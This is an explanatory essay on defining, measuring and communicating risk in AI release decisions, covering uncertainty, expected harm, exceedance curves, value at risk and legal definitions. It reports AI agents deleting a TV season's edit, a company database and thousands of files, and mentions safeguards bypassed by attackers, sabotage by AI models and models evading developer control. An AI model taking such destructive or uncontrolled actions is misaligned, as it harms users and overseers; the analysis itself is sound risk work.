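# Defining, Measuring and Communicating Risk in AI Development Decisions

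## What AI developers and deployers decide, and what they cannot know

AI risk assessment means judging what harm an AI system could do, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, so that someone can decide what to do with the system. Companies and regulators make comparable judgements before a reactor starts up or a drug goes on sale. Much of the vocabulary comes from those older fields, but AI mostly lacks their long record of past failures.

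A *model* is a trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A *system* is the model plus the software, tools and permissions around it. The *developer* trains the model, and the *deployer* puts it to use in a particular setting, such as a bank's call centre. One company can be both. An *agent* is a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, such as running commands or editing files, often without a person approving each step.

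### Who decides, and who gets hurt

Six decisions recur in the life of a system.

| Decision | Who usually takes it | Who bears the harm if it goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model | Developer | Hardly anyone yet, though a trained model is something people can steal or misuse |
| Use it internally | Developer | The developer's own staff, and outsiders if an agent acts beyond the company's network |
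| Release it | Developer | Users, and people whom users harm with it |
| Build it into a product | Deployer | The deployer's customers and staff, and anyone the product makes judgements about |
| Restrict it | Developer, deployer or government | People who lose a useful service, and people whom the remaining access still endangers |
| Withdraw it | Developer, deployer or government | People and businesses that had come to depend on it |

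Developers and deployers each have only part of the relevant knowledge. *Framing Risk* (2023), guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, points out that a developer often has no information about how customers will use a system, and that a deployer may not realise its own use carries risks the developer never saw. A system may also harm people who do not use it. For example, a tenant turned down by a landlord's screening software did not choose the software and may not know it exists.

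The available evidence also changes over time. Before release, developers have only test results, and tests miss some problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of car airbags. Engineers tested them in simulated crashes, using dummies representing people of many body weights, including infants and pregnant women, and adjusted the design. When airbags appeared in ordinary cars around 1990, they still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly. Engineers then reduced the injuries substantially by studying real accidents.

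That history supports monitoring a release and revising it as needed, provided that revision is possible. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall the copies once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), models with published weights lag less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so irreversible releases now involve quite capable systems.

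### Hazard, exposure, harm, severity and safeguard

In October 2026, an AI agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the agent had access to the production server, months of work disappeared, and the show could not air.

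The *hazard*, or source of possible harm, was an agent that could delete files and might delete the wrong ones. *Exposure* is which people or things a hazard can affect, and how often. In this case, the agent could reach the production server, which held the finished edit. On an empty test server, the agent would have been the same hazard, but it could have done no harm because there was nothing to destroy. The *harm* was the loss of the season. *Severity* is the size of the harm in a stated unit. Someone has to choose that unit, because the accident that lost more months of editing work may not be the one that lost more broadcasting revenue. A *safeguard* is anything that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as a backup or a person who must approve deletions. Any backups the producers had were evidently not enough to prevent the loss.

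Other agents have done similar things. Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At those speeds, a safeguard that relies on somebody noticing is close to useless, so the check has to come before the command runs. Press reports like these are decent evidence that the hazard is real, but they can't show how often it occurs because journalists don't write about the tasks that go well.

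Removing a hazard is usually better than guarding against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares replacing a flammable material with installing fire extinguishers. If the material remains, an unforeseen chain of events can still ignite it. The equivalent for an AI agent is to withhold permission to delete. That may make the agent much less useful, so developers often use several safeguards instead.

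Stacking safeguards reduces risk less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Suppose a factory hall has three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is 1 in a billion only if the failures are independent, and one fire in the hall could destroy all three. A backup has the same weakness if the agent can write to the server that stores it. Safeguards can also fail under deliberate attack. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* describes tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past safeguards about half the time. The risk that remains after the safeguards is called *residual risk*, and it falls on users and the people around them.

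### What a probability means

"The agent has a 1% chance of failing" can mean that the agent fails at one in a hundred tasks of some kind, which is the frequency reading. On the degree-of-belief reading, the statement expresses how strongly a person expects a failure, on a scale from 0 (certain it will not happen) to 1 (certain it will).

Frequencies are useful because other people can check them, but they depend on which kind of case is counted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) uses the example of one man's chance of living to 80. He belongs to the class of males, the class of non-smokers and the class of male non-smokers, and the share who reach 80 probably differs in each. An agent's failure rate likewise depends on whether one counts all its tasks, only those that touch a database, or only those for customers with messy records. Counting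 does not show which class is the right one. Frequencies are even harder to apply to single events. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, held that the "probability of death" of one particular person has no meaning.

Degrees of belief can apply to events that happen only once, such as the release of a particular model. However, two well-informed people can hold different degrees of belief about the same event. *Calibration* provides a partial check, since about a tenth of the events to which a forecaster gives a 10% probability should happen. For rare catastrophes, this check may take too long to be useful.

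### Two sources of uncertainty

Engineers distinguish *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from chance variation, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) assigns aleatory uncertainty to the structure under study and epistemic uncertainty to the observer. For example, wind gusts vary whatever anyone knows about them, but an engineer's figures for how much they vary come from limited weather records and improve with more data.

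Their worked example shows why the difference matters. A structure's strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10. The load on it has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. Both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and the structure fails when load exceeds strength. The safety margin, strength minus load, therefore has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of √(10² + 4²), about 10.8. The structure fails when the margin is below zero. Zero is 2.79 standard deviations below the mean, so the chance of failure is 0.27%.

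All of that 0.27% is aleatory, and it holds only if the four input figures are right. If the true mean strength is 45, the same formula gives about 1.0%, nearly four times as much. The engineer does not know which mean is correct, and a range of failure probabilities would show this uncertainty, which a single number hides. Li and colleagues complain that practitioners still mix the two kinds of uncertainty.

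Whether uncertainty counts as aleatory or epistemic depends on the model one adopts. A coin toss looks like pure chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that somebody who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict it better than chance. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. *Position* (2025), a paper on how language-model agents should handle their own uncertainty, rejects the two-way split as unhelpful for building such agents. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's practical distinction is still useful for a release decision, because the decision-maker can use it to judge whether waiting for more tests could change the answer.

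More information could often reduce the uncertainty about AI risk, up to a point. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the uncertainty about advanced AI as largely epistemic, because there is little historical data and developers know things that outsiders do not. According to the paper, much of this uncertainty is likely to persist, since a model's behaviour in the laboratory is an unreliable guide to its behaviour among real users.

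### Mean, median and percentile

Uncertainty about a quantity needs a summary, and different summaries can give very different impressions. Suppose a firm has recorded 100 data losses. Ninety cost $1,000 each to put right, nine cost $10,000 each, and one cost $5 million. The *mean* is the total divided by the number of cases, here $51,800. The *median* is the middle value when the costs are sorted by size, here $1,000. A *percentile* is the value that a given percentage of cases do not exceed, so the 95th percentile is $10,000.

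The mean is larger than 99 of the 100 losses, because one disaster accounts for nearly all of it. Either figure alone will mislead a manager, since the median makes the problem seem trivial and the mean suggests a typical loss that has never occurred. Percentiles can also express epistemic uncertainty. An analyst unsure of a failure rate can give a 5th and a 95th percentile, meaning a 90% degree of belief that the true rate lies between them.

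### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Sometimes people don't know enough even for that. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. He thought a measurable chance was hardly an uncertainty at all.

Knight's reason, set out in chapter VII of *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, was that people can group similar cases. A champagne maker cannot say which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them do, so the loss becomes a fixed cost like wages. An insurer with thousands of buildings can treat fire the same way, though the owner of a single building cannot. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory has no such group, because his situation is too unlike anyone else's. He makes an estimate, then estimates how far to trust it. Knight insisted that the two estimates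 are separate, and that what the manufacturer does depends as much on the second as on the first.

Knight also conceded that the difference between risk and uncertainty is one of degree, since fires vary somewhat and every factory extension has something in common with others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further, arguing that strictly only textbook dice and coins have known probabilities, so almost every real decision is made under uncertainty and treating one as "risk" simplifies it. That simplification is reasonable for a component with a long, well-documented record of failures, but much less so for a new type of component whose failure rate experts have had to guess. A new AI model is closer to the new component, even when its predecessor has run for a year, because nobody can be sure that the old failure rate still applies.

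Both men in Knight's examples at least know what could go wrong. In *Keep it complex* (2010), a comment in *Nature*, Stirling adds the state of *ignorance*, in which "we don't know what we don't know". Chemists regarded halogenated hydrocarbons as inert and benign until it emerged, late, that they were interfering with the ozone layer. Officials were slow to accept that brain diseases of the BSE type could spread by new routes through animal breeding and food. At first neither danger was on any formal list of risks, although a few dissenters had raised the alarm. (Decision theorists sometimes use "ignorance" more narrowly, for having no information about probabilities.)

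In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the normal condition at the frontier of AI. They sort catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has yet imagined. A drug regulator works mainly with the first kind. If a new medicine may damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is, but not how often this drug causes it. Medicine needed more than a century to build the vocabulary and reporting systems that make such counting possible. Carpenter and colleagues say that probabilities lose much of their meaning without a list of outcomes.

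The argument is strongest for the catastrophes it addresses. Many other AI harms are easier to list, and some have already happened, such as an agent deleting files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to prepare, also separates risks with documented harms from risks that remain uncertain but could be severe. So AI decisions mostly fall under Knight's uncertainty. Some risk is measurable where a system has run for a long time on similar tasks. There is also some ignorance, which grows with the novelty of the system and its freedom to act. The term *outcome uncertainty* covers risk, uncertainty and ignorance together: not knowing which results a decision will have, how likely they are, or what all of them could be.

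A risk that nobody can measure may be high or low, as NIST notes, so the lack of a measurement does not settle whether to go ahead or stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but they may leave society open to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

### An invented release decision

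In this hypothetical example, a software company stores orders, invoices and contact details for other businesses. It has built an agent that will correct and update these records on request, and it expects the agent to do 10 million tasks a year. The agent needs permission to change customers' data to do these tasks, so it might destroy some of that data. The company must decide whether to release the agent.

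The company is both developer and deployer here, so it cannot blame another firm for a gap in its knowledge. The harm would first affect its customers, then their customers, who have never heard of the agent.

After a year of service, the company could count the small slips that staff catch and reverse, and budget for them as the champagne maker does for burst bottles. But before release, any figure for how often the agent will cause a permanent loss of data is an estimate in Knight's sense, and the company also needs to judge how far to trust it. There may also be ways to lose data that nobody at the company has thought of.

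At the company's volume of work, even a fault that occurs once in a million tasks would occur about ten times a year. The company does not yet know whether its agent has such a fault, or how much data would be lost each time.

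## Choosing a definition of risk

Suppose the company's head of engineering says the agent's risk is low. Colleagues could take this to mean that data loss is unlikely, that any loss would be small, or that the average loss over many years would be low. An agent could fit one of these descriptions but not the other two.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes five technical uses of the word, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates mostly with smoking.

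| "Risk" means | Said of smoking | Said of the company's agent |
|---|---|---|
| An unwanted event that may or may not happen | Lung cancer is a risk | Losing a customer's invoices is a risk |
| The cause of such an event | Smoking is a health risk | Permission to delete files is a risk |
| The probability of such an event | A smoker's risk of an early death from smoking is about 50% | The risk of a permanent loss is one in a million per task |
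| The expected value of such an event | The risk is so many deaths a year on average | The risk is ten permanent losses a year on average |
| The fact that the decision-maker knows the probabilities | Choosing to smoke is a decision "under risk" | Budgeting for well-recorded small slips is a decision "under risk" |

When "risk" means the cause of a harm, it is a synonym for "hazard" and leaves out how often the harm happens. The National Academies' *Understanding Hazards and Risks* compares a place that has a severe hurricane every 200 years with one that has an equally severe hurricane every 20. The hazard is the same, but the first place has a tenth of the risk. In the phrase "under risk", the word has Knight's meaning, which is that the probabilities are known.

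The Society for Risk Analysis (SRA) set up a committee to define "risk" soon after its founding. According to Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, the committee gave up after four years and asked each author to explain clearly which meaning they were using. The society's later glossary, SRA (2020), still allows for different perspectives, provided each definition is logical, precise and understandable. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, calls the search for a single meaning "a futile form of linguistic imperialism". That seems right about the word in general, but each assessment still needs one stated meaning, because the choice can change which of two systems looks worse.

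### Expected harm

Professional risk analysts most often mean the expected value. The analyst lists the possible outcomes, gives each a probability *p* and a severity *x*, and adds up the products:

expected harm = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Mathematicians have calculated expected values since the 17th century, but calling them "risk" is newer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces that usage to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an influential American assessment of nuclear power plants. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, an engineering textbook page, describes expected value as an often-used definition of risk.

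The figures below show the arithmetic for one year of the company's agent. They are placeholders, not estimates.

| Worst accident of the year | Chance | Customers who lose data |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes one customer's records | 10% | 1 |
| The agent applies a faulty update to a group of customers | 1% | 50 |
| The agent wipes the main store and its backup | 0.1% | 5,000 |

The expected harm is 0.1 × 1 + 0.01 × 50 + 0.001 × 5,000, or 5.6 customers a year, although in about 89% of years nobody loses anything. The rarest accident contributes 5 of the 5.6.

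Expressing risk as a single number lets the company compare it with the cost of a safeguard, and add the expected harms of two agents even if one fault could affect both. But the number doesn't show who would be harmed. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes a hypothetical gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who then has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 if he goes in and 10 if the gas is released, so a rule that minimises expected deaths favours sending him in. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to do so, because it would be unfair to expose one man to so much danger.

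### Triplets and the exceedance curve

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, thought a single number was too small an idea to convey risk. In their account, a risk analysis answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? What are the consequences if it does happen? Each scenario *s*, with its likelihood *p* and consequence *x*, forms a *triplet*, and the risk is the whole set:

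R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Under this definition, the risk is the three rows about the agent, and 5.6 is one number an analyst can compute from them. Kaplan and Garrick prefer "probability *and* consequence" to "probability times consequence" because multiplying can give a likely small loss the same value as an unlikely huge one.

The analyst can also use the triplets to plot an *exceedance curve*, which shows the probability of reaching or passing each level of harm, here the number of customers who lose data. They sort the scenarios by severity and add up the probabilities, starting with the worst. For the agent, the chance that at least 5,000 customers lose data is 0.1%, the chance that at least 50 do is 1.1%, and the chance that at least one does is 11.1%. The area under the curve equals the expected harm, which is again 5.6 (1 × 11.1% + 49 × 1.1% + 4,950 × 0.1%). Curves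 with quite different shapes can have the same area under them, so the expected harm alone doesn't distinguish them. The Reactor Safety Study, which popularised "risk" as an expected value, also contained what were probably the best-known curves of this type.

Measuring harm may require more than one unit. Kaplan and Garrick reproduce a table for a 1,000-mile train shipment of spent nuclear fuel, with the number of people exposed on one side and the radiation dose on the other. The chance that at least one person receives at least the smallest listed dose is about 12 in a million. The chance that at least 1,000 people each receive at least a thousand times that dose is about 2.6 in a million. The software company could make a similar table with the number of customers on one side and days without records on the other.

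Any list of scenarios is incomplete, and some critics of the Reactor Safety Study did not trust its results for that reason. Kaplan and Garrick reply that the list for any alternative to building a reactor is also incomplete, so incompleteness alone cannot favour either choice. Their logic is sound, but we can still know less about one choice than the other. If the software company does not deploy its agent, its staff will keep editing records by hand, and the company knows from years of experience how that can go wrong.

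Kaplan and Garrick also propose adding a row called "other" and estimating its probability from the evidence. That evidence always includes the fact that no such accident has happened yet, which is informative for a reactor design with a long history but tells us very little about a new agent. The row also needs a consequence, and it is hard to see how anyone could state the severity of an accident that nobody has described.

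Their other extension covers uncertainty about the curve itself. The analyst imagines taking the same decision many times and recording how often each scenario occurs. Nobody has run this experiment, so the analyst gives a probability distribution for each frequency instead of a single number. The result is a family of curves. For the 90% curve, for example, the analyst is 90% confident that accidents of each size or larger happen no more often than the curve shows. Kaplan later called this "probability of frequency" format the most general and useful way to state a likelihood. A frequency alone is enough for repeated events with good records, and a probability alone is enough for a single attempt, such as a mission to Mars.

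### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Financial firms often summarise only the bad end of the distribution. *Value at risk* at the 95% level is the 95th percentile of losses, so a firm has a 95% chance of losing no more than that amount. *Expected shortfall* at the same level is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

The firm with 100 recorded data losses had a 95% value at risk of $10,000, the 95th percentile of its losses. Its expected shortfall is the average of the worst five losses, four of $10,000 and one of $5 million, which is $1,008,000. If the $5 million loss had been $50 million, the value at risk would still be $10,000, but the expected shortfall would be about ten times as large.

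Value at risk can also mislead a company that assesses its systems one by one. Suppose two agents fail independently, and each has a 4% chance a year of causing a $1 million loss. Each agent causes no loss in 96% of years, so its 95% value at risk is zero, and separate reports on the two agents would show no risk. But the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, so the pair has a value at risk of $1 million. Expected shortfall avoids this problem in this example, because it is $800,000 for each agent and about $1.03 million for the pair, which is less than the sum of the two.

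Expected shortfall is hard to estimate because it depends on the part of the distribution with the fewest observations. A bank has decades of daily prices, but a developer with a new model may have no observations of the losses that matter most.

### Standards and law

ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and counts both good and bad effects. Kaplan and Garrick instead hold that risk requires a possible loss. In their example, an heir who does not yet know whether he will receive $1 million or $2 million is uncertain but hardly faces a risk.

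The reference to objectives causes more trouble for AI. Aven, a risk researcher whose own definition comes below, asks whether there is no risk when nobody has defined any objectives. It also matters whose objectives count. A landlord's screening software may meet all the landlord's objectives while wrongly rejecting tenants. An organisation that uses the ISO definition therefore has to include the safety of outsiders in its objectives, or its assessment can leave out harm to them.

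NIST adapted its definition from ISO 31000 but dropped the reference to objectives. It defines risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, good or bad. This wording is from 2023, and NIST (2026) has released a draft successor for public comment.

The EU's AI Act covers only harm. Article 3(2), which Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, quote, defines risk as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm" and that harm's severity. (Laws on catastrophic AI risk define that narrower term separately.)

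The words "composite", "function" and "combination" don't specify how to put probability and severity together. One company could multiply them and another could look them up in a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood and severity bands. Both would comply with the definition, but they could rank the same two systems in opposite orders. The definitions also don't cover how good the evidence for the probability is.

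The AI Act classifies certain categories of system as high-risk and makes little use of Article 3(2)'s definition of risk in doing so. Zanotti and colleagues report the criticism that software classed as a medical device is high-risk however people use it, while a smartwatch that may pose similar risks can avoid that classification because it counts as a lifestyle gadget.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

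Zanotti and colleagues think the Act's definition has too little detail to guide anyone who wants to reduce a risk. They borrow three components from research on natural disasters: hazard, exposure and *vulnerability* (how easily the exposed people or things suffer damage). A risk exists only if all three are present. For a volcano, they are the eruption, the people and buildings within reach, and the lack of shelters or evacuation plans.

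They do not offer this as a rival definition. They accept the usual one and break a risk into parts so that people can see where to intervene. Different AI systems turn out to have different weak points:

- A skin-cancer detector is worrying mainly for its hazard, since a wrong diagnosis can kill.
- A recommender system does less harm to any one user, but its exposure is enormous.
- A social robot in a care home reaches few people and rarely injures them, but those people are often vulnerable.

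For the software company, the hazard is an agent that can delete data, the exposure is the number of customers whose records it can reach, and the vulnerability depends on whether those customers keep their own backups. The company could release the agent to 50 customers first, which would reduce exposure without changing the agent. Zanotti and colleagues warn that such trials can miss problems that appear only at scale.

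Disaster researchers often include the probability of the event in the hazard. Anyone who assigns numbers to the components should therefore be careful not to count that probability twice.

### Aven's definition

Terje Aven, of the University of Stavanger in Norway, defines risk without reference to probability. In his definition, risk is the events (A) and consequences (C) an activity could bring for something people value, together with the uncertainty (U) about them. A driver therefore faces risk even if no one has estimated the probability of an accident.

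Aven then uses probability to describe the risk, and wants the description to include the background knowledge behind each probability. This lets the analyst report *strength of knowledge*, a judgement of how good the evidence is, separately from the probability. The drawback is that such a description does not produce a ranking, so someone still has to read it and decide how much the weak evidence matters.

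Aven says the uncertainty exists whatever any particular assessor knows, because nobody can foresee the future accurately. Kaplan and Garrick tie risk to the observer. They describe a man in Los Angeles who reached into his mailbox, where some people had put a rattlesnake. He would have said that reaching in was no risk, but anyone who knew about the snake would have said it was very risky. In everyday usage, risk sometimes depends on the facts rather than on what the person knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who does not know whether a grass snake is poisonous. That person is uncertain but runs no risk of poisoning, because grass snakes have no poison.

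Kaplan and Garrick argue that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same risk. Even if that is true, a developer and a customer rarely have the same evidence, so anyone stating a risk should say whose evidence it is based on.

### One death a year, or a million deaths at once

System A kills one person every year. System B has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people. How their risks compare depends on which of the usual measures is used.

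| Measure, per year | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any death | Certain | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of deaths | 0 | About 1,000 |
| Value at risk, 99% level | 1 death | 0 deaths |
| Expected shortfall, 99% level | 1 death | 100 deaths |
| Chance of a million deaths | 0 | 1 in a million |

A is a million times worse than B by probability alone. Value at risk also makes B look safer, because B's catastrophe lies far beyond the 99th percentile. B looks worse by expected shortfall and by standard deviation, which economists adopted as a measure of riskiness in the 1950s. B is also riskier under the economists Rothschild and Stiglitz's principle that moving probability from the middle of a distribution to its extremes increases risk if the mean stays the same.

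The exceedance curves for A and B cross because A is certain to cause exactly one death, while B has the same tiny chance of reaching any death toll up to a million. Kaplan and Garrick accept that nobody can readily say which of two such risks is bigger. They would rather show the decision-maker both curves than reduce them to a single number, and then ask whether the preferred option is worth its extra cost.

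Defining risk as uncertainty alone would badly understate the risk of system A, since the only uncertainty is about who will die. Aven rejects such definitions for a similar reason. The number of road deaths in a country changes little from year to year, so the uncertainty is small, but thousands of people die.

Engineers have made similar comparisons. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* quotes a 1985 statement by Cohen about the worst reactor meltdown that analysts normally considered, which would cause 50,000 deaths and had a probability of one in 100 million per reactor-year. Its expected harm is 0.0005 deaths per reactor-year, and Cohen said it accounted for only about 2% of the average health effects of reactor accidents. That is a fair way to assess average health effects, but it doesn't help an official who wants to know whether the country could cope with 50,000 deaths.

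Hansson objects that defining risk as expected harm confuses a risk with how serious that risk is overall. Someone might sensibly argue that a 1 in 1,000 chance of one person dying on a roller coaster is as serious as a 1 in a million chance of 1,000 people dying in a nuclear accident. But it makes no sense to say that they are the same risk, namely 0.001 deaths. The definition also settles a moral dispute by choice of words, because it makes anyone who thinks a catastrophe deserves extra weight seem to be making an arithmetical mistake.

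Hansson argues that the real disagreement is about how to judge the seriousness of risks, and that agreeing on a well-defined usage of "risk" would not settle it.

A better reply concedes that "risk" may not mean expected harm, but defends using expected harm to make decisions. If seat-belt laws would reduce the expected number of road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will die each year, because chance variation largely cancels out over so many accidents. Hansson accepts this argument, and agrees that it can cover rarer events if a regulator applies the same rule across a large group of decisions. But he thinks some harms, such as nuclear war, are too large to average out even if every human decision followed the rule. System B is such a case. If it ran for 1,000 years, it would still have a 99.9% chance of never killing anyone.

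Defenders of expected values can also change how they count severity. If the score for an accident is the number of deaths raised to the power 1.2, A scores 1 and B scores about 16. According to Momal's *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, Farmer introduced a similar form of risk aversion in the early days of nuclear safety, and the views of a panel of nuclear safety professionals tended to support it. However, somebody has to choose the exponent, and a reader who sees only the final score cannot tell that anyone chose it.

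So Hansson is right that "risk" should not be used to mean expected harm, but expected harm is still worth calculating and should be called "expected harm". It should not be the only basis for a decision when the possible harms are as large as system B's.

### A recorded 1% and a guessed 1%

Suppose the company's old database tool has failed in 1% of many thousands of similar jobs. The company has no such record for the new agent, and an engineer guesses that it will also fail in 1% of jobs. For a single job, the two have the same probability of failure, the same expected harm and the same basic triplets in Kaplan and Garrick's sense. Their risk is also the same under NIST's definition and the AI Act's.

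The difference appears over many jobs. Suppose the engineer's 1% guess averages a 90% chance that the agent fails at 0.1% of jobs and a 10% chance that an undiscovered fault makes it fail at 9.1% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1% = 1%). Over 100 jobs, the old tool has about a 0.3% chance of failing at least five times. The agent's chance is nearly 10%, because the fault, if it exists, raises the chance of failure on every job.

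Kaplan and Garrick's family of curves represents this with a narrow band for the old tool and a wide one for the agent. The company can also use the curves to judge how useful a trial would be. If the agent fails at the lower rate, 100 trial jobs would most likely produce no failures, while at the higher rate they would produce about nine. The company would learn almost nothing from the same trial of the old tool.

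Aven would still want to know where the engineer got 0.1% and 9.1%. He imagines an analyst in the 1970s who estimates a 1% chance that an offshore diver will have health problems from diving over the next 30 years. Nothing known at the time strongly suggested otherwise, but many divers later developed severe health problems. A wider band would have helped only if the analyst had suspected that something was missing.

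Kaplan and Garrick answer complaints about thin data by saying that probability is the language for exactly that situation. That is a good reason to state an uncertainty band, but it doesn't justify leaving out the assumptions behind it, since two bands of equal width can rest on very different amounts of testing.

### What each definition is fit for

| Definition or measure | Fit for | What it hides |
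|---|---|---|
| Probability alone | Faults that always do about the same damage | How bad the harm is |
| Expected harm | Frequent, similar harms, and comparisons with cost | Catastrophes, who bears the harm, and weak evidence |
| Triplets with one exceedance curve | Showing how likely each level of harm is | Doubt about the curve |
| Triplets with a family of curves | New systems that more testing could clarify | Doubt about assumptions that all the curves share |
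| Value at risk | Money to set aside for a bad year | Everything beyond the chosen percentile |
| Expected shortfall | Comparing extreme losses | How few observations the average may rest on |
| ISO 31000 | Managing an organisation towards its goals | Harm to people its goals leave out |
| NIST and Article 3(2) | A shared vocabulary for companies and regulators | The rule for combining probability and severity |
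| Hazard, exposure and vulnerability | Finding places to intervene | How large the whole risk is |
| Aven's (A, C, U) | Decisions that rest on thin evidence | Which of two options is riskier |

For its release decision, the software company would do best to start with triplets that give a range for each likelihood, and to state plainly how strong the knowledge behind each range is. It can calculate the expected harm or the expected shortfall from these whenever someone needs a single figure, but nobody can recover the scenarios from that figure.

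## Setting the scope and writing the harm scenarios

The software company has to decide what its assessment will cover before it writes its triplets of scenario, likelihood and consequence. One analyst might count only the records that the agent permanently destroys, while another might also count the days customers wait for staff to restore their records. Even with the same definition of risk and the same test results, the two analysts could report very different figures.

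### What the assessment covers

An assessor can study the model alone or the whole system. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) choose the system, including its tools and interfaces. They treat a model's capabilities as sources of risk, because harm also depends on who uses the model and how well the targets defend themselves. The software company should also choose the system, because its model could not delete anything without permission to change records.

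Other documents set different scopes. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), part of a voluntary code for general-purpose AI, applies to providers of models, not systems, although one of its principles calls for "contextual" assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers the developer's activities as a whole, including its safeguards, its security and the models that only its own staff use. This wide scope makes sense for a company whose models write much of its code, because an unreleased model can also do damage.

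*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) warns that people who set out to show that a system is safe may choose a context narrower than its real use, and so exclude the risks outside that context.

The assessor must also choose whose harm counts and in what unit. Wisakanto and colleagues use six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and describe each level in units including deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. Placing a number of deaths and a sum of money on the same level treats them as equally bad, which is a moral judgement. Violations of rights are even harder to place, because a tenant wrongly rejected by software may suffer an injustice without losing any money.

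Anthropic measures the harm from sabotage by its own models by how much the sabotage would raise the probability of some later catastrophe. If it raised that probability from 2% to 3%, the sabotage would add half as much expected harm as the original 2% risk.

The probability of a harm also depends on the period assessed. In the invented accident, the agent had a 0.1% chance of wiping both the main store and its backup in one year, which becomes about 1% over ten years if nothing changes. Some harms also occur long after the decision that allowed them. Publishing a model's weights this year may enable an attack three years later, so assessors should state whether "this year's risk" includes that attack.

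The company can estimate the risk with or without its safeguards. The estimate with the backup in place is the residual risk. Comparing it with the estimate without the backup shows how much depends on the backup working. The analyst has to avoid counting a safeguard twice. If testers measured the agent's deletion rate while staff were approving each deletion, that rate already includes the effect of approval.

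### Three meanings of catastrophe

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, defines "catastrophic risk" partly in numbers. In the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

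- gives expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition sets a number for severity but none for probability, so developers have to decide for themselves how likely a risk must be to count as "material". It treats 51 serious injuries the same as 51 deaths and excludes ten separate incidents that kill ten people each. A cyberattack also seems to fall outside the definition if a criminal closely supervises the model, because the conduct then has human oversight. From 2027, a state department must review every year which models and developers the law should cover, but it does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. New York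 and Illinois have since passed their own laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU Code of Practice deals with "systemic risk", a term from the AI Act. The Act's definition, which Emergo by UL quotes in part, includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole that can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the businesses that build on a model. ASIS International reports that the European Commission's examples include lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over a model.

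Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, to refer to the most severe potential harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It handles SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. Its February report covers four dangers: known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel types of these weapons, sabotage by AI models, and automated research that moves too fast for society to adapt.

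The following invented cases show how far apart the three usages are. Several of the answers are matters of interpretation.

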